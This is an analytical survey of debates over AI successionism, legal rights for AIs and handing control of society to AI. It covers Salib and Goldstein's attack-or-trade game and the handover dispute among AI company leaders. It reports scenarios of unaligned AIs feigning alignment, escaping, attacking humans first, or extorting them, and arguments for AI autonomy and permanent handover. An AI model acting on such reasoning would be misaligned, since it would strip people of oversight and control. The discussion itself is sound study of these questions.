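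Critch's definition of successionism therefore excludes Barnett, who does not accept human extinction. He does accept humans losing control of the future as long as they give it up willingly, but it is unclear what would count as willingly. A farmer who sells a field to an AI consents to the sale, but not to a world in which AIs own nearly all the fields, which she may never have been asked about. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment is largely about changes of this kind, where many individual choices lead to an outcome that nobody chose.

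Barnett also accepts some risk of a violent takeover. He considers it unlikely, doubts that a pause in AI development would make it much less likely, and thinks faster medical progress could save billions of lives.

### Why he does not put human control first

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett questions the assumption, held by most people who worry about AI, that the main goal is to prevent human disempowerment. This is partly because he doubts that humans would use their control well. He had argued in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023) that getting an AI to do what people want is different from getting it to do good. He predicts that people with perfectly aligned AIs would mostly use them to raise their own consumption. Humans already make animals suffer for cheap food. If the ability to suffer made AIs more productive or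 cheaper to train, their owners would have a reason to build AIs that suffer, and solving alignment would not stop them.

Barnett also thinks people underrate the lives that unaligned AIs might have. Such an AI might have varied goals, be conscious and have a life worth living. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post, he suggests that many effective altruists are instead picturing a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. Someone might also favour a human future because they are certain that humans are conscious but only 70 per cent sure that AIs would be. Barnett replies that this doesn't settle the comparison, because AIs might be more conscious than we are, or more inclined to promote everyone's welfare. But they might also be less conscious, or conscious and miserable. His reply gives us a reason not to value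 an AI future at zero, but it falls well short of showing that such a future would be as good as a human one.

Barnett also argues from fairness. We let children grow up, take on adult freedoms and sometimes become very powerful. He sees no reason to deny the same freedoms to an AI with the same mental capacities merely because it isn't biological. Protection from cruelty would not be enough for such an AI. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes welfare laws, which treat a being as a passive recipient of care, from rights that let it act for itself. Adults mainly need such rights, and he concludes that sophisticated AIs would too.

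Unlike a child, an AI could make a million copies of itself overnight, all with the same aims and, under shared rights, all entitled to own property. So someone who thinks AIs deserve equal respect could still refuse them some of the freedoms we give adults.

### Christiano's earlier question

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, asked in a 2018 post when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He disagreed with the intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. People with this intuition think of AIs as children, but Christiano pointed out that we also create corporations. It is as easy to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit as it is to imagine automated children making strange art. He thought neither comparison was accurate enough to settle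 the matter.

Christiano distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI might be a moral patient, which would make it wrong to torture. It might also be a good successor, meaning it would be reasonable to hand it the future because what it wants is worth bringing about. But a being that can suffer might have worthless or horrible aims. He also worried that companies would learn to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, which would make it harder to find the ones that deserve sympathy.

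Christiano's test case was an AI that came out of a simulated civilisation whose inhabitants had evolved as we did. We could not be sure of their values. But if civilisations in our position generally treated each other well, each might do better than if all of them insisted on keeping control. Handing control to such an AI might therefore be preferable to a serious risk of extinction. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay on his post, considers whether an unaligned AI could have value by our standards as well as its own.

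One reader objected that if we would trust the simulated civilisation because its values resemble ours, then it is aligned after all. But Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The simulated people would not be aligned with us in this sense, because they would not be trying to do what we want, even if they wanted good things.

Barnett and Christiano make overlapping arguments about moral patients, but Barnett is much more willing to let unaligned AIs gain power. Christiano never treated his argument as a reason to worry less about alignment. He founded the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

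### Control as a cause of conflict

Barnett's practical argument doesn't depend on AIs having any moral value. In April 2024 he wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that no single AI was likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property.

Barnett developed this in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, published that December. He argues that the first unaligned agents will be too weak to take over, and that their owners will be able to alter or delete them at any moment. The two obvious ways for such an AI to protect its goals are to escape or to persuade people to free it. Meanwhile, it has every reason to pretend that it shares its owners' goals. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris lead a research programme called AI control, which aims to stop unaligned AIs from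 causing a catastrophe even if they try. Barnett doesn't want to abandon such controls, but he thinks that if we rely on them alone, we will have to outwit ever more capable AIs forever, while they keep getting better at deceiving us.

Legal rights would give an AI a way to pursue its goals openly. A paperclip maximiser, for example, could earn a salary and buy paperclips. If it broke the law, prison or deactivation would interrupt that work. Barnett thinks humans would lose little by granting these rights if alignment proves easy, because an aligned AI could give its earnings back to them.

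### A game in which both sides attack

Barnett took the legal proposal from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, which has since appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* (2026). The paper describes a game with two players, humans and AIs. The AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are moderately powerful. They might defeat humanity, but they would run a real risk in trying.

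Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the government would back the company if the AI resisted. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, which gives humans who foresee that a reason to attack even earlier.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make the attack permanent, since a surviving opponent could retaliate. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

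| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

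The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order is based on the assumptions that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some resources (more if both sides fight), and that attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they use this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

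Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has little to lose. A law against deleting them might seem more promising. If it made owners treat AIs somewhat better, an AI that obeys might get 1,500 and humans might get 3,500 from exploiting it. The AI would then prefer obedience to a war that would bring it 1,000, and humans would prefer exploitation to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

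This peace is fragile. To keep it, humans must give up more than 1,000, or the AIs will fight, and must have more than 3,000 left, or exploitation will stop being worthwhile. Such a law can therefore work only if a one-sided attack was originally worth more than 4,000. The peace is also perverse, because if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best by attacking them. And since every improvement for the AIs comes out of the humans' share, the AIs have good reason to suspect that humans will take it back.

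### How contracts change the payoffs

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without an enforceable contract, each is tempted to cheat, the buyer by not paying and the seller by not delivering, so they never make the deal. A court that makes cheats pay removes the temptation.

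Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But they can make small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power to spend on its own goals. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the two sides repeat such deals for as long as neither attacks, and each gains 3 points per round. After 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack.

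An AI's right to make contracts depends on other rights. An AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner can confiscate the proceeds, so it needs property rights. It also needs to be able to sue people who damage it, because otherwise they could threaten it into accepting work. Salib and Goldstein compare these rights, which fall short of legal equality with humans, to those corporations already have. They take no firm position on votes for AIs, and they think rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make humans less safe.

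The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on generous assumptions. In the model, an attack fixes a player's total at 5,000, regardless of what it has already earned from trade. A real attacker might keep its earnings and take the spoils as well. Its choice should then depend on how much trade is still to come, and an AI that expected trade to end soon would have a reason to attack, however rich trade had made it. Salib and Goldstein do specify that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round.

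They also leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. The same formula applies if *d* is the chance that trade survives from one round to the next. If a round lasts a day, trade must have less than about a 20 per cent chance of ending in any year, or no number of rounds will be enough. Larger gains from each deal would relax this limit.

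Even when trade pays best, both sides still have to trust each other:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI that expects humans to attack should still attack. If long-run trade is worth *c* and the probability that humans will trade is *p*, trading gives the AI *pc* on average and attacking gives it 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better when *p* is greater than 1,000/(*c* − 4,000). Peace therefore depends on trade being worth much more than war. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI must be 99.9 per cent sure that humans will trade, but at 6,000 it needs only even odds, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent.

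Salib and Goldstein think the law can supply some of the trust. If humans grant rights while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, they give up something valuable, which shows that their commitment is sincere. But Salib and Goldstein also try to reassure people who fear that early rights would be irreversible. They say humans would probably unite to override those rights after a frightening attack, and an AI might reasonably wonder what else would make humans do so.

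Proponents of shared rights cite research on humans as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they come from groups of people with roughly equal abilities, and the hardest question about AI is what happens when one side becomes far more capable.

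### What humans would have left to trade

The main objection to the game is that AIs will keep trading with us only while we have something they want, or while they would lose something by attacking us. Salib and Goldstein accept this. Humans own nearly everything at the start, but once AIs have bought whatever they need, peace through trade depends on the value of human labour.

They reply that human labour could stay valuable even if AIs become better at every job. Suppose a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost billings, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. The accountant is slower but has a comparative advantage because she gives up less valuable work to do the return.

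An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers would never have enough computer chips, however clever it became, because there are infinitely many primes. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but running the robots would take chips away from that search. It could do better by hiring humans and paying them with, say, a vaccine formula.

This works only if humans don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein say that if energy were the bottleneck, the AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would remove that bottleneck by inventing fusion reactors.

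Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. An AI will pay a person no more to maintain a server than it would cost the AI to do the job itself. Salib and Goldstein think this cost could be high because the AI's chips would be so valuable to it. But if chips became cheap, the maximum wage would fall, possibly below the cost of feeding a worker. Land and water could become bottlenecks too.

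Their second reply concerns the cost of war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40 per cent. However, the terms depend on each side's strength. If the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent and humans only 8 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but humans might have to accept little more than 8 per cent.

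Humans could try to ensure that AIs would lose a lot by going to war. An off switch would help even if it only sometimes worked, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. The law could also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs would have more reason to obey such laws once they had property to lose.

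An AI strong enough to win a war without losses, and with no need for human labour, would have no reason to cooperate. They write that if AIs are already this strong when humans first consider giving them rights, "we are dead either way." On their account, rights do harm if they let a moderately powerful AI grow into such an AI. They argue that this is less likely than rights preventing a war, but they base that conclusion on a model in which war is practically certain without rights. Someone who thinks humans could keep such AIs under control for a long time has much less reason to risk granting them rights.

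### Barnett and his critic on the long run

A critic commenting on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compared Barnett's argument to giving burglars our money so they don't have to sneak around. Whatever the legal limits are, an AI that would gain by crossing them will look for ways to do so. A paperclip maximiser can make more paperclips if it is allowed to own property, and more still if it can also get away with starting a pandemic that benefits it.

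Barnett replied that people with very different values live together peacefully when institutions reward cooperation, and that fraud and violence usually fail. The critic thought this underestimated how much human institutions depend on human psychology. Most people never seriously consider murdering anyone for profit. A society can cope if about 1 per cent of its members are sociopaths, because nearly everyone else, including police and judges, cares about its norms. It is much harder to see who would enforce the law if almost everyone were looking for a chance to break it.

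Another participant suggested that corporations and states are also fairly ruthless, and that we have learned to live with them. The critic answered that corporations capture their regulators and hide the harm they do, and that the humans who run them still need breathable air.

Barnett concedes that humans may become economically irrelevant in the long run. He argues that this would also make us less of an obstacle, much as hunter-gatherers rarely get in anyone's way today. We do destroy wild animals that pose no threat to us because we want their land. But Barnett thinks humans would be better placed than animals, since we can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance our abilities to keep up. He also suggests that AIs may adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, because each of them could one day be the weaker one. That gives AIs a reason to protect outdated AIs, but they could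 exclude humans from the norm, since no AI will ever become human.

The critic's final worry was extortion. A negotiated settlement can be better for both sides than a war and still be dreadful for the weaker side. As AIs need and fear us less, they can demand more, until the best offer we can get is a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Barnett replied briefly that he did not think extortion would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He expects us to get at least a comfortable retirement. But the critic's worry is about who would get the new wealth. However much there is, AIs could still demand all of it, and then demand what we had before.

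## The case for letting a benevolent AI govern a surviving humanity

Under shared rights, humans would have to keep bargaining with AIs that want other things, and Barnett's critic feared that the terms would get steadily worse. Supporters of handover want to avoid this bargaining by giving lasting control over humanity's direction to an AI, or a small group of AIs, that already wants what is good for people. Humans would survive, probably in comfort, but would no longer choose that direction themselves.

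People in the AI industry often picture this future through Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity and humans live well in their care. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first of three newsletter posts on handoverism, reports that Elon Musk considers the novels the best picture of a future with AI. In 2015 Musk feared that humans would end up like an AI's pet Labrador, but by Parekh's account he has since accepted that prospect.

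### Handover and delegation

A hospital that lets software read its scans has delegated a task. Its doctors still judge the results, and they can go back to human radiologists if the software gets worse. After a handover to an AI, nobody could take back control unless the AI allowed it.

In practice the difference is one of degree, because a hospital with no radiologists left can hardly use its right to switch off the software. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then keep every legal power over their machines without knowing how to use it. This would be gradual disempowerment of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it could leave people as powerless as a handover would,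 without anyone having chosen it.

The change could also start inside an AI company, if its AIs took over the work of building the next AIs. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much of that work companies have automated, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Alexander's defence of handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". He separates it from successionism, which he defines as the view that AIs should rule the Earth even if that means steamrolling human interests. He says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Under handoverism, humans still put their own interests first, but putting aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Parekh reports that Alexander finds this plausible.

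One argument for letting an AI govern is that government is a service that machines could automate. People want safe streets and fair courts, and they employ officials to provide them. If an AI could provide them better, replacing the officials would be no stranger in principle than replacing translators.

Some people at Anthropic reason similarly, according to the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). They argue that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

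The comparison with driving works where people agree on the goal and can measure it, as with reducing road deaths. But much of governing is deciding between people who want different things, such as higher pensions or better schools, and no statistic shows who should win. Customers can also dismiss a company whose service disappoints them, but after a handover people could not dismiss an AI government, because it would control the police and the courts.

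Alexander describes five versions, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest how much each AI would control. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments, so a Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to humans until they crossed some line. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, suggests an AI in an office designed for a person, and Parliament of Angels suggests several AIs sharing power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

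Even an AI with a narrow job might need enormous power to do it. To stop anyone anywhere from building a catastrophic weapon, a night-watchman AI would have to see nearly everything and be able to overrule any government, and only its own restraint would keep it from doing more. The limited versions therefore require almost as much trust as the godlike one, but if the AI deserved that trust, they would leave people far more to decide for themselves.

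Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth version. If we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

### What "to our own satisfaction" would require

Alexander's condition excludes most of the frightening cases, since an AI that mistreated people would not be fully aligned. But we could wrongly conclude that an AI was aligned. Suppose that half of the godlike AIs we might build would be aligned, and that all of the aligned ones and one in ten of the misaligned ones would pass our tests. Of the AIs that passed, one in eleven would be misaligned. If the misaligned ones were clever enough to pass every time, half of the AIs that passed would be misaligned, the same share as before testing.

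Handing control permanently to an AI could turn out better or worse than delegating to it and keeping the power to overrule it. Let *B* be the gain if the AI is aligned, *L* the loss if it is misaligned, and *p* the probability that it is aligned. Permanent handover is worth it only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must be greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss would be twenty times the gain, we would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the AI is aligned. The AI that passed the first set of tests would not qualify, because its probability of being aligned is about 91 per cent.

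A supporter of handover can reply that *B* might be very large. If humans keep the power to overrule a superintelligence, some humans will hold that power, and they may be corrupt or cruel. A permanent handover to a kind AI would protect everyone else from them. The danger is real, but handover doesn't avoid it entirely, because somebody would have to choose the AI and decide that it was ready. Alexander's "our own satisfaction" could mean the satisfaction of a company's safety team, a president or most of the world's population.

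Teslo says concrete accounts of how handover would work in practice are hard to find. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety, the most concrete one.

### Democracy, consent and usefulness

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a world where humans no longer decide the future, or at what point most people would have consented to live in such a world. Elections could continue, but the people elected would not have the final say.

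A supporter could propose a worldwide referendum. That would be much better than leaving the decision to a company, but because the handover would be permanent, the losers could not try again as they can after an ordinary election. The majority would be deciding for the minority and for everyone born later. Nobody consents to being born under an existing state either, but people have reformed states, overthrown them and emigrated from them.

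Teslo also complains that supporters of handover almost take for granted that human labour will be permanently displaced, and have no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another. Retired people often live well without jobs, and parents and friends would presumably still matter after a handover, though Teslo thinks even relationships seem uncertain. People might need one another less if an AI gave better advice and comforted them more skilfully. A kind AI could leave some work to humans for their own good, but they might find it hard to take pride in work they knew it had left for them.

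### Zhou on self-determination

Jack Despain Zhou objects to being governed by an AI, even one that would look after him. "I do not consent," he writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He published the essay shortly before his daughter was due, and he doesn't want her to grow up in a future somebody else has designed.

Zhou also argues that nobody can meet Alexander's condition. In his view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so no complex mind is perfectly aligned even with itself. He therefore thinks humanity has no single "coherent extrapolated volition" for an AI to serve. That is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou adds that some conflicts cannot end with everyone winning, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

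Existing governments create losers too, and most people don't conclude that nobody should govern. Zhou's argument therefore depends on permanence and the concentration of power. It is strong against the godlike version, but weaker against a parliament of AIs that humans could still vote out. Alexander could also reply that an AI could govern much better than people do without satisfying every wish. That would be a weaker condition than full alignment, though, and if an AI only has to be better than politicians, it is less obvious why its rule should be permanent.

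Part of Zhou's objection would hold even if alignment were perfect. He thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can improve themselves, and that a machine that solved all our problems would take away that opportunity. He sees an early sign of this loss in how many presentations, emails and articles now sound like Claude. The people who wrote them gave up their own voices voluntarily because it was convenient, and a benevolent AI could make life far more convenient.

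Zhou also hopes that if people write forcefully enough about what they want, an AI given control of humanity's story will "hand the pen right back". This is awkward for the godlike version, because if most people want to govern themselves, an AI that cared about their wishes might decline to govern them. Alexander could accept that result, since he would have asked the AI to do as it saw fit, but then the handover would have achieved very little.

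### Mowshowitz on the alternatives

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that handover is a bad solution. But he thinks every alternative he has heard is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He believes most leaders of AI companies have no better plan, even though they know people don't want a handover. He thinks they talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that humans and wiser AIs will work something out together.

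Mowshowitz's example of a serious alternative is a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself thinks we would quickly lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz admires the post but points out that the scheme would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

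An OpenAI employee who posts as roon describes the pressure behind this instability. It is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, he writes, but organisations with very different goals end up accelerating AI development and "giving more of oneself to it". A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to competitors that don't.

Mowshowitz reaches his conclusion by eliminating the alternatives, so a better alternative could overturn it, and he says he would welcome one. If competition would break an agreement to cap progress, it could also break the agreement he prefers, which is not to build superintelligence. A ban may be easier to check than a cap that keeps moving, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

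### Amodei's disavowal

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies in late November 2026. Mills reported on the 25th that many people at Anthropic think humans should give up some of their power to make decisions and leave these to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mowshowitz called Mills's description of Anthropic uncharitable at best, arguing that anyone who lets an AI write code already lets it make some decisions.

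Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. In a post Castro quotes, he denied believing that we should "surrender human free will" to AI and wrote that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he rejects the argument from better service because he thinks people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which would be wrong even if autocrats made decisions faster.

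Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks letting it complete tasks on its own, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and will save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems too autonomously.

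Connor Williams doesn't believe the disavowal, and argued on 5 December that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have made much more explicit statements.

Several of the earlier remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks. In February 2026 Amodei told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we will want to turn decisions over to AI. That month he told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In 2024 he imagined AIs leading scientific research and "ordering humans" around. In none of these cases would an AI govern a country, although it would be dangerous for a democracy to depend on an autonomous army.

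Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to reconcile with the disavowal. In it he describes, as one possibility, an economy in which superintelligent AIs distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he notes that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. According to Parekh, he also once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. He may admire the Culture's comforts without wanting its system of government, or he may have changed his mind, but he has not said either. In support of his denial, he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight and warned against tyranny through AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he did not address his previous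 remarks on the subject.

The evidence about his colleagues is similarly mixed. Parekh lists Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. Mills's sources say some employees agree that people will eventually cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that it would often be right to do this safely instead of fighting to keep control. An old company slide that surfaced in a lawsuit describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". These are better evidence of opinion inside the company than of Amodei's own views, and expecting a handover is different from wanting one. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which an AI would make better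 decisions.

Mowshowitz opposes handover but says that, as far as he knows, the disavowal matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to an exception was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, and he doubts that the company fully approved it.

Williams is right that some of Amodei's earlier writing makes AI rule sound attractive, but the remarks Mills and Parekh report don't show that he wants to make it permanent. Amodei's statement opposes handover in principle, but it leaves open how voters would keep making decisions that matter if AIs do the research, write the software and run much of the economy.

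### What OpenAI has said

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. OpenAI's leaders had been among the most vocal about human control. In June 2026, the company said that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". In November, Castro reports, Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

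Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He told an audience at Harvard to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on that lecture, Ball says his views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

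OpenAI's fullest statement is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Alexander would accept that loss of control if he were satisfied the AI was aligned. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

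This proposal is more specific than a slogan, but it depends on other companies agreeing to the same limits and on a way to compare an AI's abilities with people's. The limits could loosen as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety and alignment increases. If OpenAI came to trust an AI completely, it would have to decide whether to keep limiting it.

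## The charge of motivated reasoning

Some critics focus more on why anyone would want humanity to make way for AI than on whether it should. They suspect that people believe AI would be a worthy successor because the belief is comforting, especially to those who build AI and fear what it might do.

Jan Kulveit makes the fullest case for this in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics is the study of why some ideas, or memes, get copied from person to person more than others. Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies are "false and dangerous", but he leaves most of that argument to an appendix. He aims to explain why they may spread "irrespective of their truth value".

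### How relief could spread an idea

People pass ideas on for many reasons. Some ideas are useful, like the rule to stop at red lights, and some belong to religions that tell their followers to win converts. Kulveit focuses on ideas that spread because they relieve a conflict between a person's existing beliefs.

He explains the conflict with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and adjusts when it is wrong. The brain has many models of the world, and two of them can conflict. An engineer may think of herself as a good person and know the argument that machines much smarter than us would probably escape our control, yet spend her days making machines smarter. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. If she hears an idea that lets her keep her job, her fears and her good opinion of herself, she will probably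 like it and repeat it to colleagues who have the same problem.

One reader replied that being a good person is something the engineer wants to be true, not really a prediction. That seems right, and it simplifies the account to a theory of wishful thinking, in which people with the same wish give one another reasons.

Kulveit calls the engineer's problem the builder's dilemma, and he describes four other tensions around AI. People value being needed and being good at things, so they feel sad at the thought of machines making them obsolete. A possible catastrophe is dreadful to think about. Most people want to be on the winning side of history, so they are tempted to embrace whatever looks unstoppable. And because technology has mostly made life better for centuries, it is hard to accept that the next invention could be a disaster. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people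 who are socially close to AI development, and to grow as human-level AI approaches.

A story that relieved all of this would have to make AI workers the heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Kulveit doesn't think anyone deliberately writes such a story. People combine ideas they already know, repeat the combinations that others like and forget the rest. Our engineer might hear at a party that humans are cruel to animals, read the next week that AIs may be conscious, and remember that earlier reformers won rights for people others looked down on. Together, these ideas let her see herself as a civil-rights pioneer rather than someone who endangers humanity.

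Contempt for humanity makes the loss of humanity seem smaller, as when Daniel Faggella writes that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Admiration for AI minds makes the gain seem larger. Believing that the change is inevitable relieves the people building AI of responsibility.

But people can relieve the same tensions without giving up on humanity. Kulveit lists some popular ways, such as believing that the good guys should build powerful AI first, that safety researchers need to be close to the work, or that the risk is not that high. The engineer could adopt any of these beliefs, still see herself as a hero, and explain it to her parents without alarming them. Kulveit accepts that successionism is a less common result. His mechanism may explain why she needs some story, but not why a few people choose successionism.

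### When AIs repeat the story

Chatbots can now pass ideas on too. Kulveit thinks that, without moderation, the chatbot personas that last will be those that persuade users to protect them, for instance by claiming to be conscious or by forming an emotional bond. AI companies counter this because they want their products to seem harmless, and they often train them to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects AIs to end up spreading mild versions of successionism, with talk of partnership, cosmic evolution and the moral standing of AIs, but he says the overall effect is unclear.

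These mild versions are closer to Matthew Barnett's idea of shared rights than to human extinction. To show that chatbots spread successionism, Kulveit would need evidence that people move from the mild ideas to the drastic one.

In a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit gives a reason to expect worse. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today. Kulveit argues that an idea that ruins the people who hold it soon loses its believers, and that this has always limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be to its own followers. If ideas come to spread mainly among AIs, this limit no longer applies.

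Kulveit gives a silly example of how this could begin. In 2024 Google's AI advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce, repeating an old joke from Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and soon AIs were citing the article as a source for the recipe. He fears a similar loop with ideas about the future. He predicts a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is moral progress, so that losing power "will probably feel fine".

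One reader objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa believers to spread, yet those ideas haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another reader answered that such ideas would be indifferent to the Xhosa, not hostile. But that answer also weakens Kulveit's argument. If AIs carried most of our ideas, we would lose a safeguard, though that loss wouldn't by itself produce anything harmful. Kulveit's best candidate for a harmful idea is one that persuades people to spend their resources on spreading it through AIs.

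### Explanations from Silicon Valley culture

Other critics look for the cause of successionism in where AI developers live and how they grew up. They think San Francisco makes it unusually easy to see humanity as a failure. People sleep on the pavement outside offices full of brilliant engineers, the city government seems unable to help, and driverless taxis pass by. Someone who generalises from this may conclude that only machines work well.

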